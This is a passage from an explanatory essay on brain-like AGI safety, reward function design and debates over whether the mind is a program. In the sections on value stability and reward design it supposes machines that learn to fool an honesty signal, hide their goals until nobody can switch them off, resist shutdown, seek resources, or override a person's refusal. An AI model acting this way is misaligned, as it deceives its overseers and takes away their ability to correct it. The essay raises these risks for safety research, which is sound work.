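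These atlases record which genes each cell uses and roughly where it is. They don't show how the cells are wired together or what makes them fire, so a programmer couldn't derive a reward function from them. According to Asterisk, testing the theory properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

### How fine the copy has to be

Researchers could avoid the search for drives by copying an entire brain. In 2009, after IBM researchers announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, The New Atlantis published a critique that set out what researchers would need to know to make such a copy, including which physical properties of the brain a simulation can leave out. The IBM simulation included little besides the neurons' electrical firing, and according to the critique, nobody had justified the omissions. Experiments on worms and flies have since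 partly shown which properties can be left out when simulating small circuits.

Maps of mammalian brains are still tiny. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections. It had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive. A year earlier, another group mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which produced 1,400 terabytes of data. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger, so mapping it at the same resolution would produce over a billion terabytes.

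Computers can already simulate many more neurons than anyone has mapped. In 2025 Anton Arkhipov, Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a mouse's whole cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections. But they filled in most of the connections from general data about cell types. A simulation like this doesn't contain what any particular mouse had learned, so the same method couldn't reproduce Marta's concern for the river.

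Byrnes expects brain-like AGI long before anyone can copy a whole brain, because engineers would only need to copy how the brain's learning algorithms work, not what they have learned. He estimates that the drives lie in the roughly 4% of the brain outside these learning algorithms. That is still around 50,000 cubic millimetres, so a complete map isn't close, but Byrnes hopes to need much less. He expects the circuits for social instincts to follow fairly simple rules that turn certain inputs into certain outputs. He suggests that researchers might understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of people's social behaviour.

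The contents of the other 20% of the behaviour would matter a great deal. If it included whatever stops people from being cruel when they are angry, a machine with most of the human instincts could be worse than one with none.

Researchers could test one drive at a time. They could write a program that predicts when a mouse's company-seeking neurons fire, silence those neurons, and have the program stimulate their targets whenever it predicts firing. If the mouse still seeks company normally and still learns the same preferences for particular companions, the program describes that drive finely enough. This resembles Chalmers's thought experiment of replacing neurons with chips, but it would measure behaviour and leave open what the mouse feels.

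Even an accurate copy of a whole brain might teach us less than people expect. The critique in The New Atlantis noted that someone could simulate a falling apple perfectly without discovering Newton's laws.

### How much comes from upbringing and a body

A child responds to kindness partly because of how children's brains work, so raising an AGI in a loving family, as people often suggest, could help only if programmers first built in that response. Byrnes points out that some families have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes resulting in horrible injuries.

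Children's experience also matters. In 2000, researchers in Bucharest began a trial with 136 young children from Romanian orphanages and placed a randomly chosen half with foster families. At three and a half, about 49% of the fostered children had a secure attachment to their caregiver, compared with about 18% of the others. Because the children were assigned at random, genes are unlikely to explain the difference. Narvaez (2014), in *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality*, suggests that even changes in ordinary childrearing may be altering people's moral sense. This is plausible but much harder to show, because families and societies that raise children differently also differ in many other ways.

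Byrnes thinks childhood may matter less in the long run. A child may behave as her parents want while she lives with them, then move far away and live as she likes. A machine that never stops learning would also adapt to the world it ended up in. But it might do something irreversible before it had time to adapt, or change its own code to preserve its early wishes.

Raising a machine through conversation with people would also slow its development. If it ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain, it could have about 20 years of experience in a week, but 5,000 hours of conversation would take about seven months, even nonstop. Companies that skipped the conversations would be far ahead. Byrnes suggests letting the machine watch sped-up videos, with labels that mark which characters deserve admiration, but nobody knows whether that would work. Researchers could start by giving copies of one artificial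 learner the same drives but different childhoods, some with companions who respond to them and others with only recordings, and then comparing how they treat strangers.

Byrnes is less worried about the body. He mentions the Irish writer Christopher Nolan, who won acclaim even though he couldn't control his limbs. If intelligence turned out to need a body or hormones, programmers could add virtual ones. This is a good answer about intelligence, but Nolan had hunger, pain and a heartbeat, so his life is weak evidence about what a mind without any of these would value.

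### Whether the values would last

Even a machine that began with good values would keep learning, which Byrnes thinks creates a dilemma. Suppose a signal marks which of the machine's acts are honest. If the signal keeps training the machine's reactions, the machine may learn to pursue whatever sets off the signal, including ways to fool it. If the training stops, the machine has to face new inventions and ideas with reactions it learned before they existed. Byrnes finds both outcomes unattractive but thinks we have to accept some version of one, as parents do when raising children.

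Power could also weaken a machine's motive to be honest. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A machine that could lie without any chance of discovery might never have that thought. He doubts that this shame fully explains his honesty, because he also dreads being caught in lies that nobody would mind, while he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest, and that a machine could keep such pride even as it became much more powerful, if its designers produced it in the right way. But he has always lived among people who could catch him, so his own case can't show what would happen without them.

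Sympathy could be dangerous by itself. A machine that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes relies on the approval drive to prevent this, since it leads people to respect one another's wishes and to take pride in doing so. He argues that a machine with a very strong sympathy drive would ignore people's wishes and that a very weak drive would have no effect, so there should be a good setting somewhere in between.

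The right setting may change as the machine invents new things. Suppose it assigns a value of 10 to respecting Marta's refusal, and values a pleasure at 0.1 times its strength. It won't force a drug on her that produces a pleasure of 50, because that is worth only 5. But it will force one on her if it later invents a drug that produces a pleasure of 1,000, which is worth 100. A programmer could limit how much pleasure counts, but would have to choose the limit before anyone knew what the machine might invent.

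Researchers could test for such changes by training artificial agents in a simple world and then giving them new powers, such as the ability to lie undetected, to see which habits survive. The results would be most useful for agents that can't recognise a test. At present, when a learning system misbehaves, programmers turn it off, change something and try again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once a system can plan well enough to hide its goals until nobody can switch it off. Good behaviour in a test would then be poor evidence of its values, so researchers need to understand what keeps values stable before they have a system that could deceive them.

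### Designing the reward function

The 2026 revision of Byrnes's series lists eight open problems and rates each out of five. He gives five to working out human social instincts, extending concepts such as "helpful" to unfamiliar cases, proving anything about what the parts of a learned world model mean, and combining everything into one plan. He gives three to building a large world model that people can read, building a secure place for testing AGIs, and checking whether his own neuroscience is right. Anyone who doubts the neuroscience should probably rate checking it higher, since Byrnes says that if it is wrong, the rest of the series should be discarded too.

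The eighth problem, new in this revision, is designing reward functions, which gets four. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues for this work because researchers may well return to reinforcement learning as the path to AGI. They have put much more effort into maximising rewards than into deciding what to reward. A companion post, *Reward Function Design*, asks which reward functions would produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power, and offers human social instincts as evidence that such functions exist.

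Existing practice suggests that the problem is hard even for modest goals. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. For example, a reward function that gives a car 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a crash favours driving over staying parked, even if the car crashes every 150 kilometres. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* reports that experts typically choose such numbers by adjusting them until the system learns quickly and does well.

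*The Reward Problem* concludes that people should stop writing reward functions by hand, because general methods with more computing power have usually beaten human designs. An automated search might well find better rewards for driving. But the search needs a criterion for good results, and for a machine that is supposed to care about people, choosing that criterion is most of the original problem of designing a reward.

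In a discussion of *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that if programmers could write the perfect motive as code, they could give it directly to the part of the machine that plans, and wouldn't need to train it with rewards. Reward design is therefore for motives that nobody can write as code. It depends on predicting what motives a learner will develop from its rewards, and Byrnes thinks researchers don't yet understand how rewards shape those motives.

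Byrnes uses honesty as an example. If programmers reward a machine when a man called Hugh approves of it, it will probably learn to seem honest, because that wins his approval. Byrnes would rather give the machine an innate dislike of confusion. A machine that enjoyed clearing up confusion might admire people who do it well, want to be like them, and come to take pride in telling the truth. He thinks something like this happened to him. He would have such a machine study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it finds. He says he expects this plan to fail, and prefers it only because the others seem worse.

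Making a machine dislike confusion is a roundabout way to make it honest. The theory behind this approach is based largely on one person's temperament, so it needs testing on other people. Researchers could begin by studying whether people who especially dislike being confused are also more honest when nobody can check.

### Leaving the philosophy open

Most of this work can go ahead without a theory of consciousness. Byrnes believes that a brain-like AGI would be conscious whether or not its designers wanted it to be, but he tells readers who disagree to keep reading, since nothing else in the series depends on it. He also declines to say whether a program that sorts numbers is "motivated" to sort them. A machine that plans to stop people from switching it off is dangerous whatever it feels, and engineers can study its plans like any other behaviour.

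This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it has limits. If Seth is right that the brain's functions are hard to separate from its living material, a program that leaves out the biology may act differently too. Byrnes's sketch relies on the machine briefly simulating other people's feelings, and he isn't sure whether his plan for an honest machine requires it to have human-like emotions. If it does, researchers who train and delete thousands of versions should want to know whether those emotions are felt. Byrnes expects many people to care about AGIs that have charm and an animated face, whatever philosophers conclude.

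The designers of a sympathetic machine would also have to decide whom it should sympathise with. Byrnes wants it to care about people and not about teddy bears, and he leans towards letting it treat animals well only because people want that. Any such choice would be hard to defend without a view about which things can feel. If the machine met a neuron-by-neuron copy of Marta running on a computer, Chalmers's view would imply that the copy could suffer as Marta does, while Seth's would cast serious doubt on whether the copy could feel anything.

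## The most common confusions

Some arguments about minds and values go wrong because they treat two different claims as one. For example, someone might conclude that values aren't computable because no utility function represents them. Both supporters and critics of computationalism make this kind of mistake, and most of their mistakes are based on something true.

### "There are no souls, so the mind is a program"

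An anonymous commenter on Euan McLean's *Is the mind a program?* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the forum's writers had repeatedly argued for physicalism and against souls but had never made a convincing case for computationalism. The commenter said another user had made the same complaint several times. Many people on the forum nevertheless assumed that a scan of someone's brain, running on a computer, would be that person.

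Physicalism doesn't imply computationalism, because it leaves open which physical facts a mind depends on. Block, for example, is a physicalist who thinks that living tissue might matter in ways a program leaves out. A person's weight also depends entirely on physical facts, but a computer that calculates it doesn't have to weigh the same. Computationalism doesn't imply physicalism either. Chalmers accepts computationalism but isn't a physicalist about consciousness, because he thinks that physical facts produce experience only with the help of extra laws of nature.

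*AI and the Church-Turing Thesis* (2012) makes a more careful argument, listing three positions for someone who denies that the mind is computable. These include that the mind has an extra metaphysical ingredient and that it is a *hypercomputer*, which can do things no Turing machine can. The list is reasonable for people who think no program could do what a mind does. Searle and Block instead deny that running such a program would be enough for a mind, and they can do so without taking any of the three positions.

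Searle made the opposite mistake in 1980, when he wrote that the computational view makes sense only if one assumes, as dualists do, that the brain doesn't matter to the mind. Computationalists think a mind always needs a physical system to run on, though that system can be made of different materials.

An argument against souls helps computationalism a little. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to souls, 40% to a physical mind that is a computation, and 30% to a physical mind that isn't. If she becomes convinced that there are no souls, the second probability rises to about 57% and the third to about 43%. But the odds between the two physical views are still four to three, and only evidence about which physical facts matter could change them.

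### What Turing didn't prove

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland quotes two claims about computation as misunderstandings. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that, according to Turing's results, a standard computer with enough time and memory can compute "any rule-governed input-output function". Searle, who opposes computationalism, wrote in 1992 that "Church's thesis" trivially implies that a computer can simulate the brain.

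The Church-Turing thesis is only about what a clerk could calculate with paper and pencil. Some rules are definite, but no Turing machine can follow them. One such rule is to answer "yes" if a program eventually stops and "no" if it runs forever. Copeland describes an imaginary machine that could follow this rule. It takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, it finishes infinitely many steps in two moments. In that time it could run any program, even one that never stops, and then report whether the program stopped. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and it may be physically impossible, but the thesis doesn't rule it out.

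*Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007) examines two attempts to repair the argument by replacing the Church–Turing thesis with a claim about physics. The modest claim is that any physical system that computes can compute only what a Turing machine can. Piccinini finds this plausible for something like a brain, but we can apply it to brains only if we already know that they compute. The bold claim is that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical system does. Genuinely random processes would refute it. Even if it were true, it would apply to stomachs as much as to brains, so it couldn't explain what is special about minds.

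The fallacy is easy to commit. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini describes his astonishment at finding that, in his own entry on artificial intelligence in a new encyclopedia, he had drawn a conclusion about what computers can do from the words "If Turing's thesis is correct".

A better argument that a program could simulate a brain comes from physics. In 2013 the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci asked people to stop using the Church-Turing thesis as a trump card. One of his readers replied, much as Chalmers argues, that the known laws of physics are computable. The reader added that any exception must be so subtle that physicists haven't noticed it, and that a messy biological system like a brain is unlikely to use it. This is good evidence that a program could approximate Marta's brain, but new discoveries in physics could overturn it.

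### Brains and desktop computers

In 2016 the psychologist Robert Epstein argued that the brain isn't a computer, partly because people don't store accurate copies of what they see. *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016) answers with an invented conversation in which a man hears that some Americans have built a flying machine. When he learns that it has no feathers, he says it can't fly, because everyone knows that things that fly have feathers.

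A machine can compute without working like a desktop computer, which uses digits, follows a stored program, and carries out many of its instructions one after another. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a machine that predicted tides. Each of its wheels moved a pulley up and down in time with one influence on the tide, such as the moon. A wire over all the pulleys added up their movements and moved a pen, which drew the height of the water. The wheels all turned at once, the quantities varied smoothly, and the machine had no stored program. Brains may compute in a way that resembles neither machine.

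Supporters of computationalism are partly to blame for the confusion. An essay in The New Atlantis points out that defenders of AI regularly call the mind software and the brain hardware, but rarely justify this by looking at how computers work. According to Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?*, the slogan may mean that the brain stores and runs programs, as a desktop does, or only that the mind is the way the brain's computations are organised, in which case the brain needn't contain any programs. Epstein's point about memory is at most an objection to the first, stronger claim.

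The stronger claim deserves consideration because people can learn a wide variety of tasks, sometimes just by hearing instructions, and computers get a similar versatility from stored programs. But it needs its own evidence. Someone who makes only the weaker claim still has to explain what kind of computation the brain performs, since Kelvin's machine also computed and nobody thinks it had a mind.

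### Treating functionalism and computationalism as one view

In 2005 Paul Churchland argued that functionalism is false because the brain is a neural network and doesn't work like a Turing machine. Piccinini uses this argument as his main example of confusing functionalism with computationalism.

Functionalism could be true even if the brain didn't compute, since a thing can be defined by what it does without computing anything. A brake, for example, is whatever slows a vehicle down. If the brain does compute, it needn't work like a Turing machine, since neural networks compute too.

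Churchland's evidence does count against theories such as Fodor's, on which thinking is the manipulation of sentence-like symbols. Studies of how neurons work can support or undermine a computational theory. Refuting functionalism would require something different, such as two creatures whose inner states do all the same things although only one is in pain.

Piccinini suspects that Putnam combined the two views partly because he thought that everything is some kind of automaton under some description. On that view, calling the mind an automaton doesn't distinguish it from anything else. Chalmers suggested to Piccinini that computation might be enough for thinking even though it isn't enough for digestion. Piccinini objects that a description of causes and effects detailed enough to determine all of a system's behaviour would capture digestion too, while a less detailed one might leave out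 part of the mind. Chalmers can answer the point about digestion with his example of the metal stomach, but he still has to show that the pattern of causes and effects leaves out nothing mental.

### Assuming that an algorithm is sealed off

McLean, who used to accept computational functionalism, distinguishes a theoretical version from a practical one in *Two flavors of computational functionalism*. In the theoretical version, a simulation of a brain accurate to the atom would have the same experience as that brain. In the practical version, so would a much simpler simulation that could run at the brain's own speed on a computer that fits on Earth.

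*Is the mind a program?* argues that the practical version is probably wrong. That version requires a description of the brain that is simple enough to run, contains everything about the person's experience, and is *causally closed*, meaning that the description at one moment is enough to predict the description at the next. If the description lists only which neurons are firing, for example, we must be able to predict which will fire next without knowing anything about the chemicals between them.

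McLean doubts that any description of the brain meets all three conditions. He compares evolution to a programmer in a hurry, who adds each new feature by changing lines all over the code until everything depends on everything else. Keeping software separate from hardware also uses more energy, and computers that integrate the two more closely can be 10,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones.

His main biological example is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP also carries signals between brain cells, and it breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less active and seems to make people sleepy. A simulation might therefore have to include ATP, then whatever affects its movement, and so on until it was too complex to run.

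Byrnes replied that causal closure is the wrong requirement, because algorithms can have inputs. A program that sorts lists needs a list, and Marta's brain receives new information whenever she opens her eyes. Algorithms can also take in random noise. Suppose a program estimates a quantity by random sampling and gets its random numbers from a wind gauge. It might report 7.98 on one run and 8.01 on another when the right answer is 8. To reproduce either run exactly, we would have to simulate the weather, but the weather isn't part of the algorithm.

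We can adjust the test of grouping and stepping to allow for this:

next group = G(present group, input from the senses, noise)

McLean accepted that algorithms can have inputs and edited his post to make this clearer. He also agreed that causal closure comes in degrees. His concern is that fine physical details might affect the brain's algorithm systematically. Suppose the temperature inside a brain varies between 38 and 39 degrees. A simulation might work if programmers set the temperature to 38.5, or it might need random temperatures within that range. Either would be easy to program. But if the algorithm depends on the exact pattern of warm and cool spots, the programmers have to simulate how heat moves through the brain.

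This is a better objection, and only neuroscience can settle it. McLean admits that the evidence for any single mechanism is weak, but thinks there are so many candidates that at least one probably matters. If there were 20, each with an independent 10% chance of mattering, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But one reader pointed out that, for the objection to hold, the mechanisms that matter must also take a lot of computation to simulate. Another reader, who had spent 23 years in computational neuroscience, argued that if consciousness depended on all these details, people would lose it whenever they came near a magnetic field.

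The practical version of computational functionalism is about experience, which may be harder for a simulation to preserve than values. Byrnes imagines his building manager tossing a coin to decide whether to set the basement thermostat to 20 or 20.1 degrees. The difference would eventually change Byrnes's thoughts, but he would still be himself. If Marta lived there, she might think of phoning Ilse on a different evening, but she would still care about her sons and the river. So a simulation could fail to reproduce her exact thoughts and still have her values, unless her values also depend systematically on fine physical details.

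### Expecting a brain-like machine to share human values

People who suggest raising a brain-like AGI in a loving family seem to expect that a machine that learns as children do will come to care about what people care about. They treat good motives as coming with the ability to learn, much as Hawkins does when he describes the neocortex as hoping for a better future.

A machine could learn exactly as a brain does and still have a different reward function. According to *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the programmers could use any reward function they liked. Suppose they give the machine a reward of +10 whenever a river drives its turbines at full power. For Marta, a flood at her clean-up site is worth −10. Both learn that heavy rain comes before these events, and after every storm both adjust their estimate of heavy rain's value by half the error.

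| Storm | Marta's estimate of heavy rain | The machine's estimate of heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | +5 |
| 2 | −7.5 | +7.5 |
| 3 | −8.75 | +8.75 |

The machine might come to like dark clouds and empty valleys that would make good reservoirs. A person who runs a dam may also like to see the turbines at full power, but usually because of her salary, her pride in her work or the people who need electricity. The machine could want the turbines to keep turning even if nobody were left to use the electricity, which probably no human has ever wanted. It might understand very well why Marta loves the river, but use this knowledge only to predict when she will protest.

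A machine trained with reward may come to value whatever seemed to bring the reward about, and not necessarily the reward itself. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever hundreds of times an hour to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. But a rat that has never felt the stimulation has no reason to want it. Marta can understand that an electrode would give her far more reward than her sons do and still refuse it, because she judges the offer by what she already cares about. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, made a similar point about AI systems in 2022. Some learners do come to want the reward, as the rats did, and others don't, so programmers can't tell what a machine will value just by reading its reward function.

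A machine with human social drives and the right experiences might still develop values much like ours. Even the turbine machine would probably share a few human aims, such as continuing to exist and controlling resources, because these help with almost any goal. Sharing these aims would not make it kinder, and would make it more dangerous.

### "If values are computed, they are arbitrary"

In 1985 the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson wrote that ethics as we understand it is "an illusion fobbed off on us by our genes to get us to cooperate". Some people draw a similar conclusion from the idea that brains compute values. For example, several of Yudkowsky's readers thought his theory that "right" refers to a computation was a form of relativism.

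A moral judgment can be computed by an evolved brain without being arbitrary. People also use evolved brains to work out that 7 × 8 is 56, and anyone who answers 54 is wrong. To show that moral judgments are illusions, one would have to show that the process behind them has no connection to moral truth, or that there is no moral truth.

Ruse and Wilson's worry is still serious. Marta can check her multiplication by counting, but she can check a moral judgment only against other judgments from the same brain. If people had evolved different social drives, they might have had different moral feelings and been just as sure of them. That is a reason to be less confident about morality, but it would be equally strong if the brain didn't work by computation.

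Other people make the opposite mistake and treat whatever the brain computes as right. Delphi, the model trained on people's judgments of everyday situations, predicted what people would say, though answers such as "it's wrong" sounded like moral verdicts. If its developers had trained it on the opinions of slave owners in 1800, it would probably have said that slavery was fine, which would have been a terrible moral judgment even though it predicted their opinions accurately.

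The claim that Marta's brain computes her values describes how she comes to have them. It doesn't settle the moral question of whether she should act on them. Even Yudkowsky, who thinks "right" refers to a computation, doesn't believe that whatever someone's brain concludes today is right, since people can be mistaken about what their own values imply.

Facts about how a person came to have a value can still matter to moral reasoning. Suppose Marta thinks another volunteer is selfish, then realises she first thought so in the week he won an award she had wanted. Her envy gives her a good reason to reconsider, though it doesn't prove her wrong.
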